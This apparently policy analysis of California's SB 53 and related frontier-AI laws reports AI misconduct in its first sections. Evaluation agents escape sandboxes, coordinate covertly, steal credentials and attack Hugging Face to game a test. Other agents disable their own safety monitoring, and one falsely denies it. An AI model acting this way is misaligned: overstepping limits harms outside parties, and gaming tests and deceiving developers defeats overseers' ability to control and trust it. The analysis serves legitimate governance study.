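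METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face's own investigation suggested that they were instead trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. On both accounts, the agents attacked a real company to do better on a test.

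The known damage was limited. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models, datasets, applications or packages. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. In a report on August 26, it acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. It said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

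According to the state, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Under SB 53, as under any law whose reporting deadlines run from discovery, a developer that monitors its models badly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, OpenAI published six more cases, the first it released under its own disclosure policy (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). By mid-October the total was 19, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest cases "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In one case from June, an agent breached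 an Australian government health portal, and the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

### Why the state did not count the break-in

California said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The table applies the law's four categories of critical safety incident to that attack and to two cases of weakened monitoring that OpenAI described in October.

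| Kind of incident | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Weakened monitoring, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No reported injury | No reported injury |
| Actual harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack with little human control, but no sign of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury | Possibly loss of control, but no reported injury |
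| Deceiving the developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents got around the controls; deception and increased risk are both arguable | One agent made a false denial; increased risk is arguable |

The third row shows the law's main gap. Hundreds of agents escaped and attacked a company for more than two days, but the loss of control did not count under the law because no one was hurt. The injury requirement would have excluded the attack even if the agents had copied every dataset on the platform.

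Deception is the only category open to much dispute. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably does not apply. Whether the agents deceived OpenAI is less clear. Software can escape through a flaw in a sandbox without misleading anyone, and the agents used the stolen credentials mainly to fool Hugging Face. The unauthorized message board looks more like concealment, if the agents used it to avoid notice.

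The state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It could reasonably argue that a group of agents that can break into an outside company without human help might be able to do the same to a hospital or a power company. But the developer decides first whether the definition applies, and it has little incentive to read the definition broadly.

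SB 53 also may not cover an experimental model partway through training. The law applies to a model that "was trained" above the compute threshold, and such a model may not have reached that threshold yet, even if its developer plans to exceed it.

#### The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring

The October cases come closer to the legal definition. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish a task, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

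These agents were doing ordinary work inside the company, so the exclusion for tests of deception does not apply. An agent that merely takes an instruction too broadly has not deceived anyone. The agent that made the false denial fits the fourth category better, but it had already weakened the monitoring by then, so a court might ask whether it used deception to get around the controls. If OpenAI's benign explanation is right, the increase in catastrophic risk was probably small, but the company cannot be sure of that unless it can explain the behavior.

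Monitoring failures matter because many companies have few other ways to supervise the models they test. According to Johnson, METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor these models, or on written instructions to restrain them.

OpenAI may have reported one or both of these cases to the Office of Emergency Services, but such reports are confidential. Under the current definition, the office's first yearly summary for legislators could report few or no incidents.

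#### Should near misses count?

Supporters of a narrow definition can reasonably argue that SB 53 is about catastrophes, and that other laws already deal with hacking and stolen data. A state office that received reports of every minor failure might also miss the important ones.

But near misses are useful because catastrophes are rare. American aviation rules require operators to report some failures of an aircraft's flight controls even if it lands safely, so that investigators can learn about the fault before it causes a crash. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 came closer to this approach because it did not require proof that a model's deception had increased catastrophic risk. Its definition would probably have covered the agent that lied about the monitoring, but might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, since it is not clear that the agents deceived OpenAI.

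### Calls to strengthen the law

Senator Wiener responded to the break-in by arguing that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Pho reports. He is probably right about incident reporting. SB 1047 would have required developers to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request or important controls failing, even if no one was hurt. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack increased that risk, or whether the models had cost enough to train to fall under the bill, but it would have had a much harder time arguing that it did not have to report the attack than under SB 53.

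It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its ban on using an unreasonably dangerous model had an exception for evaluation, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation. The bill's duty to take reasonable care might have led the company to build a better sandbox, especially with the threat of larger penalties. But OpenAI already had a sandbox and monitoring, and might have considered them reasonable until they failed.

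In 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

On August 21, a month after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin describes the company as the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had urged the state to avoid duplicating the rules of other governments.

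OpenAI now wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents as conduct that "could bypass" an outside organization's security and expose its confidential data. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around a company's internal security.

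OpenAI's definition would be an improvement because it does not require an injury or $1 billion in damage, and the word "could" seems to include failed attempts. It would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face.

However, the definition fits that attack better than it fits some of the other incidents. It would not cover agents that damage only their developer's own systems, as in the October monitoring cases, where the agents weakened OpenAI's controls. The request for stronger internal security addresses part of that problem. A model that files a false police report might do harm without bypassing any security or obtaining confidential information. Legislators could solve this by requiring reports of any serious loss of control, whoever owns the affected computers.

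OpenAI's emphasis on models in training is also somewhat misplaced. Extending the law to such models would remove the doubt about when a model passes the compute threshold. But if the law still required death or injury, OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in as a loss of control.

The request came ten days before California's deadline for passing ordinary bills in 2026. A bill drafted in response would most likely have to wait for Newsom's successor and the new legislature, which convenes on December 7.

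### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on September 30. On November 16 he sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court.

The first of Bonta's two main claims is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the California Attorney General's Office, the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

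The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Classic examples are a blocked road or a polluted river. California cities and counties have extended the doctrine before, most notably against former makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Bonta argues that a future loss of control could put any computer connected to the internet at risk. OpenAI can answer that a possible future attack is not yet an interference, and that the attack on Hugging Face affected five datasets. The state's reply will depend partly on how many other attacks it can prove.

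#### Eighty incidents or twenty-seven

Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports a further allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, or about a third.

The numbers should be read with caution, because OpenAI may have used a broad definition when answering investigators, and some of the undisclosed cases could be trivial, such as an agent opening a website it was supposed to avoid. No rule clearly required OpenAI to publish them. The gap would matter more if OpenAI had given the impression that its list was complete, or if the missing cases were as serious as the published ones. Bonta says he cannot tell, because OpenAI has refused to give his office details of every incident it knows about.

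California learned of the 80 incidents through an investigation it opened after a public scandal. SB 53's reporting system did not require OpenAI to report even the incident that caused the scandal.

#### What the state wants, and SB 53's part

Bonta asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance. He also wants the company to return any money or property it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations, and pay up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

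On its own, that penalty is small. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both defendants liable for all of them, the total would be $400,000:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled or the number of misleading statements it circulated. With as many users as OpenAI has, the fines could be enormous. However the violations are counted, the orders to change its testing and surrender profits might cost the company more than the fines.

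The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, and the opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law treats violations of most other laws as unlawful business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Breaking those policies would also violate SB 53, but only if they were commitments in the company's published framework.

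Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 allows him to seek civil penalties but does not expressly provide for a court order to fix the underlying problem. Its ban on false statements is also narrower than the Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state challenge any business statement likely to deceive the public without proving that the company meant to deceive.

This partly supports opponents of frontier laws who argue that existing law is enough. A state without SB 53 could have brought much the same case if it had similar consumer and nuisance laws. But the case came four months after the attack, the state is still fighting for basic information, and a judgment may take years. Existing law lets California punish unsafe testing after it goes wrong, but does not provide early warning.

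#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports published since July, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. OpenAI also said it would keep working with the attorney general's office, which is hard to reconcile with Bonta's claim that it obstructed the investigation. The redacted documents and the correspondence about the subpoena should eventually show which account is more accurate.

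Pusateri is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. On November 12, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that the companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. Its examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

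Those examples differ greatly in seriousness, and a total in the thousands means little without a common definition. Unlike Bonta, the groups must also show that they lost money or property, as this law requires of private plaintiffs. Still, an industry-wide failure would not excuse OpenAI if it misled the public about its own precautions, and is a better argument for a general rule than for leaving the company alone.

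### Whether the state can use what it receives

Six days before Bonta filed the suit, the Carnegie Endowment published advice on implementing laws like SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may lock in useless rules and waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to reduce this problem by producing evidence that legislators can use to write later rules.

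Judged by that aim, SB 53's first year was disappointing. The law ensured that the public could read developers' frameworks and system cards, and the Codex dispute shows that outsiders can use them. But the most important new evidence about loss of control came from a victim, voluntary disclosures and the attorney general's investigation. The state may have learned more from developers' confidential summaries of the risks of using their models internally.

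Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as trusting companies to manage risks while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. That is generous, since SB 53 lets the state read companies' disclosures and investigate but does not provide for routine outside checks. They recognize this weakness and conclude that California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller reporting of serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces better AI. That might happen inside a company long before a release, so the state would have to rely mostly on the confidential summaries.

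Their report identifies three choices that will shape how well the law works: which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials sort through information about incidents. The Codex dispute shows why detail matters, because OpenAI and its critics would have had much less to argue about if the company's framework had stated exactly when a model needs extra safeguards and which tests determine that.

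Sorting incidents will become harder if California adopts a broader definition. OpenAI alone reportedly counted more than 80 losses of control during testing. The Office of Emergency Services, better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes, would need people who can tell a harmless mistake from an early sign of danger. It has begun to find them, including Michael Chen, who helped write the report and now works there.

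But the office must compete for such people with the companies it oversees, which can usually pay more than the state. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group and also worked on the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI. Both finished this work before changing jobs, so the moves don't discredit their advice, but they do show how small the pool of experts is.

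## Do disclosure and testing duties make AI safer, and at what cost?

The state laws have made some safety promises enforceable, but there is little evidence so far that they have made any model safer. Complying seems cheap for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The clearest change in company behavior is mixed, because Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate framework to satisfy the law but kept their more ambitious safety policies voluntary.

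### Promises that bind

A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks little more than embarrassment. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released another model that lied 49 percent of the time, just under the limit.

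SB 53 was not yet law at the time. If a large developer did the same today with a frontier model, California's attorney general could sue. A numerical limit would leave less to argue about than the wording in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, but xAI still found an exception, and a court might accept it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a paper on how to grade these frameworks, notes that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear".

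The requirement to publish a framework changed less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had already published one by December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Tran's *Governing Frontier AI* (2025) argues that the law also compels openness from companies that have neglected it, such as xAI, which critics had faulted for opaque safety testing. xAI was among METR's twelve, so in its case the law adds a report on each new frontier model and a penalty for ignoring the framework.

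### Competition and the temptation to test less

A developer that spends an extra month on testing bears the whole cost of the delay, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer model. Each company therefore has a reason to test less than it would if its rivals had to test too.

The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's main justification was that less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down and others did not. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.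 In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also noted that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if competitors did not match them.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and some companies now make such a pause depend on what competitors do.

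In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, compares it to the state's data security law. When companies competed by neglecting cybersecurity, New York required them to maintain reasonable security and report breaches. Research on breach notification gives the comparison some support. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) estimated that state notification laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent, a modest effect.

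The comparison fits the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 better than it fits the final RAISE Act. The data law sets a common minimum of reasonable security and requires companies to tell affected customers about a breach. Under SB 53 and the final act, each developer writes its own standard, and incident reports go confidentially to the state. Competitors can all lower their standards together, as long as they do so publicly. So the argument from competition, though sound, supports a stronger law than any of the three states has.

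### Early warning and outside checks

Supporters also expect reporting to alert governments before a danger becomes a disaster. SB 53 failed its first major test of this because OpenAI's July break-in fell below the reporting threshold. The fault is in the law's definition of an incident, which legislators can fix.

A more basic objection is that governments can learn more by testing models themselves. CSIS reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Federal testers with direct access to a model probably learn more about it than California does from a company's summary. But the agreements are voluntary, and a company that expects a bad result can delay access or withdraw more easily than it could escape a legal duty.

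Publication is also supposed to help people outside government. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that investors can use the documents to judge their exposure, businesses that build on a model can see what liability they might inherit, and researchers can spot weaknesses that many companies share.

Google's framework let the Midas Project, a watchdog group, ask the company a precise question about its testing, but gave the group no way to check the answer. In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. The framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, Gallagher writes, Google first answered that its evaluations of the earlier model applied, then added that it had run more.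 A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers, plausibly but without proof, that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

Evidence from other industries on whether publication improves safety is also mixed. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about a fifth after Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) reexamined the data and found that a large salmonella outbreak before the grades appeared could explain the drop. The grades may therefore not have made people safer, even though they are much easier to understand than a long AI safety framework.

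### One policy for the law, another for the public

Critics predicted that companies would make vaguer promises once the promises became binding. This has largely happened.

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. The company said its older and more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" and says that it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She writes for a group that campaigns against such retreats, but it is undisputed that Anthropic keeps the two documents separate.

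Anthropic also wrote that SB 53 ensures that companies cannot abandon their safety practices "quietly". Two months later, it dropped its pause commitment and published the new policy with its reasons. The law had little to do with the change, because the commitment was in the voluntary document.

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a similar arrangement. It called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of California and the European Union. The Codex dispute three months earlier had been about the Preparedness Framework. In a similar dispute today, critics would probably have to show that OpenAI had violated the new framework as well.

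Parts of the new document are specific. A model reaches the highest cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. But it decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold partly through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and it calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". The section on safeguards does not tie any safeguard to a particular tier, so an outsider would find it hard to prove that OpenAI had left one out.

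David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that public report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania led hospitals and surgeons to improve their scores partly by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse. An AI developer can likewise reduce its legal risk by promising less, or by not declaring that a model has reached a dangerous level. GovAI notes that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to make that declaration even without a law behind it, because declaring a higher level would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause.

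Two points count in the laws' defense. Both companies kept their voluntary policies, so the public did not lose the more ambitious documents. SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements, in any document, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could still have a case if a company claimed to be following its voluntary policy when it was not. But a company could still weaken that policy, and the obvious remedy is for legislators to set some minimum commitments themselves.

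### The model or the misuse

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute objects to regulating models at all. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he argues that the real danger of weapons is access to the materials, and that training a model to behave well prevents accidents better than it stops determined criminals. He adds that developers increasingly rely on protections outside the model, such as content filters and real-time monitoring.

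Building a biological weapon takes materials as well as advice, so controlling the materials is worthwhile however models are regulated. The research on this danger does not favor controlling materials over regulating models, or the reverse. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes an exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, along with companies that might not screen DNA orders. The researchers recommended both outside evaluation of models before release and stricter screening of DNA orders. The exercise did not test whether anyone could have made the pathogens.

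Rinehart's argument is weaker for cyberattacks, which need no dangerous materials, and weaker still for loss of control, where there may be no criminal to stop. His point about filters and monitoring also does not count against the current laws, because a framework under SB 53 has to describe safeguards against catastrophic risk, and the developer can put them inside the model or around it.

### What compliance costs

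Published estimates of the cost are few and rough, and none of those below covers SB 53 itself.

| Rule | Author and sponsor | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule for frontier developers, proposed under President Biden | Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency proposing it | Agency's own estimate | 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 each for 15 companies |
| The same rule | Rinehart, for the American Enterprise Institute | Asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers | 280 to 1,140 hours per company in the first year |
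| RAISE Act, as drafted in June 2025 | Rinehart, for the American Enterprise Institute | Asked leading chatbots to read the bill | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year |
| EU AI Act | Earlier studies that *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites | Not specified there | Up to €400,000 for some systems, or up to 17 percent of development costs |

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) uses chatbots to estimate the cost of AI laws because official estimates often rest on an analyst's personal judgment. A 2018 federal review found one official estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart calls his own figures "heroic". For the federal reporting rule, two of the three chatbots came close to the official estimate of 333 hours, and the third gave an estimate more than three times as high. Rinehart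 thinks the spread in the chatbots' estimates for the RAISE Act suggests that the law's cost is unpredictable, but it may only show that chatbots are poor at this task.

Even his highest figure is small for a large developer. For the risk assessments that California's privacy rules require, his article on costs gives two hourly rates: $56.40, a blend of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, and $148 for an outside cybersecurity consultant. Applied to the RAISE estimates, these give a first-year cost between about $60,000 and $416,000:

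1,070 × $56.40 ≈ $60,000

2,810 × $148 ≈ $416,000

The higher amount is 0.08 percent of $500 million, the revenue of the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. If the true cost were ten times as high, it would still be under 1 percent of that revenue. The final act should cost less to comply with than the June 2025 draft because it lacks the draft's audits and release standard.

Trade groups said the federal estimate was much too low. The highest dollar figure Rinehart found for that rule, $815,500 a year, came from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company and equals 0.16 percent of $500 million. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports the European figures, which are for AI systems generally and do not transfer well to frontier models. Seventeen percent of a $100 million training run would be $17 million, which is implausible for paperwork about tests the company already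 runs.

None of this includes the time safety researchers have to spend writing for lawyers when they could be studying models. Rinehart doubts that the duties would bring much benefit. He asks why a company with working safeguards should keep test records for five years, and why a model that has passed an audit should also have to meet a standard of reasonable risk. But old records let investigators find out what went wrong after an incident. The kind of audit Illinois requires shows whether a company followed its plan, and a reasonableness standard would also test whether the plan was any good.

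It is harder to tell whether the new reports change developers' decisions. No developer is publicly known yet to have changed a release because of a report that SB 53 required. Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 after testing it, which shows that assessments can affect decisions, but no state law on frontier models required that assessment.

### Security leaks and immature tests

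Detailed disclosures could help thieves or hostile governments, but the laws give companies ample room to prevent this. Developers can redact their published documents for security reasons, and California's emergency office may show summaries of internal risks only to staff with a specific need to see them. OpenAI's new framework mentions encryption, multi-factor authentication and approval by more than one person, all of which an attacker would expect anyway. A state archive of several companies' confidential risk summaries would be a more attractive target than these published documents. But a company could also use redactions to hide weak testing from outsiders.

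The objection that legislators will write today's immature tests into law is even weaker against the current statutes. SB 53 prescribes no tests or passing scores, which Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, considers a strength in a field that changes so quickly. Tran lists Ball and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, among the opponents of SB 1047 who praised SB 53 as more balanced. The objection would matter much more if legislators added minimum standards, as many safety advocates want.

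### Whether a fine deters

SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, regardless of the company's size. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The gap between the two caps therefore widens as companies grow. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year in 2026, and it has grown since.

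| Annual revenue | SB 53 maximum per violation | EU maximum by rate |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1 million (0.2%) | $15 million (3%) |
| $20 billion | $1 million (0.005%) | $600 million (3%) |

In the first row, the EU's fixed sum would apply whenever a euro is worth more than a dollar, so the maximum would be slightly above $15 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour.

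Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a promised test and releasing a model two weeks early, and had a one in four chance of having to pay the maximum fine. The expected fine would be $250,000:

0.25 × $1 million = $250,000

The expected fine would match the gain only if a court counted 200 separate violations. Lawyers may worry that a court would do so, because SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation, but a company cannot assume that a court would be either that severe or that lenient.

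SB 1047 would have imposed much larger penalties, linked to the cost of training. Those penalties would have shrunk as training became more efficient, even if the models became more dangerous. Penalties based on a percentage of revenue avoid that problem, but they would do little to deter a well-funded startup with no sales.

The law firm Steptoe warns in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that developers who violate the act could lose their users' goodwill as well as face fines. Business customers may care more than individual users, because a supplier's broken safety promise could make them liable too. A published promise can also be used as evidence in a lawsuit under another law, where a court may be able to order changes that cost more than any fine. These pressures are strongest when a violation is public and easy to understand, which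 gives companies another reason to write vague frameworks.

### Have companies delayed models or left?

Opponents of SB 1047 warned that developers would leave California or withhold models. No clear case of either has emerged under SB 53, although the law is less than a year old and a company that left or withheld a model might not give its real reason.

Europe's stricter rules appear to have delayed or prevented access to some new models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta did so most often, with about 26 percent of its releases in the EU. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation.

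But the main cause of the delays was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, though its provisions on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. The European record therefore gives little support to the claim that safety disclosure leads companies to delay or withhold models. It is not direct evidence about American state laws, which require less.

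### Those who want stronger duties

Other critics say these laws require too little. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited" after comparing it with ten principles of AI governance. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. That is correct unless the company has promised to do so in its framework. These critics disagree about what should be added.

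#### Minimum standards

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to set binding standards based on the industry's best practices, update them as the technology changes, and have emergency powers. Gallagher would leave the technical details to an independent body. She points to financial accounting, where a private board of experts supervised by a federal regulator, not the companies being audited, writes the rules that auditors apply. Her approach would deal directly with the weak frameworks, but accounting boards can draw on generations of experience. AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure some of the most important abilities, so early standards would probably have to cover procedures, such as how long to test and who must approve a release.

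#### Licensing and the power to block a model

Under a licensing system, a developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. OpenAI advocated this in 2023. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed testing modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The evaluator in OpenAI's federal blueprint, published eight days earlier, could not block a release.

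Only the power to deny a release license can stop a company that insists on releasing a model. This power also depends the most on good tests, because a false alarm would keep a useful model off the market and a missed danger would give the public false confidence. Large companies could withstand the delay better than small ones. A release license would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. To cover such cases, regulators would also have to supervise development.

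Moses (2026) reports in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California's Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop recommendations on mandatory outside verification, auditors embedded in companies, kill switches and broader incident reporting. On December 7, legislators introduced a bill to strengthen SB 53 and a much more aggressive one, SB 27. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that SB 27 would limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research, set minimum spending on safety, and delay the use of new models in developing their successors. He supports the bill but accepts that it could seriously slow progress. He says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago because he would have worried too much that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively.

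#### Liability

Liability would make developers pay for the harm they cause, or at least for harm caused by carelessness, as SB 1047 proposed. The government would not need to choose the right tests in advance, because each company would have a financial reason to find them. Published frameworks could help courts decide what a careful developer does. California has taken a small step in this direction with SB 813, which makes a voluntary audit by a state-approved body relevant evidence in a later lawsuit against the developer.

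Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion could reduce the chance of a $50 billion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. The precaution would be worth $50 million to society but only $2 million to the company:

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

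0.001 × $2 billion = $2 million

The company would have no financial reason to spend $10 million on the precaution, even though society would gain $50 million. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers could price the risk, which would require reliable information about each developer's models and safeguards.

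## Should states regulate frontier AI, or only Washington?

Many people on both sides, including Senator Wiener, OpenAI and Anthropic, would accept a good federal law. They disagree about who should regulate until Congress acts, and whether states should be able to require more than federal law does afterward.

### The case for federal rules alone

Frontier developers sell the same models in every state. Perault and Ramaswamy want Congress to govern that national market and warn states against "imposing their parochial preferences" on it. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* adds that AI involves interstate commerce and speech much more than the older technologies that states helped regulate.

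The appellate lawyer William Jay objects to the power that state regulation gives large states. In Andreessen Horowitz's discussion *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, he says some state laws make a developer file disclosures before it can release a model anywhere. He concedes that the burden may be small, but says companies would need "New York or California's permission" to do business elsewhere. "Permission" is too strong for SB 53, since the developer only has to publish its documents and California cannot withhold approval. But large states do influence the rules elsewhere. New York adopted most of California's text within months, which Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call the "Sacramento Effect". People in Ohio use the same models but cannot vote for lawmakers in either state.

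The national security argument for federal regulation, which OpenAI used against SB 1047, is strongest where regulators would have to test models. Judging whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon may require classified knowledge, and California's emergency office has only begun to hire AI specialists. States also lack the power to take some measures, such as export controls. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the federal government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

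But none of the three state laws requires officials to test or license a model. An attorney general does not need a security clearance to prove that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. States are also responsible for the hospitals and emergency services that would have to respond to an attack, so they have their own reasons to want a warning.

### The case for the states

Perault and Ramaswamy provide the best evidence for the other side, which wants states to regulate frontier AI. They count more than 100 AI laws enacted by states in 2024 and none by Congress. If only Congress could regulate frontier models, there would for now be no laws specific to them.

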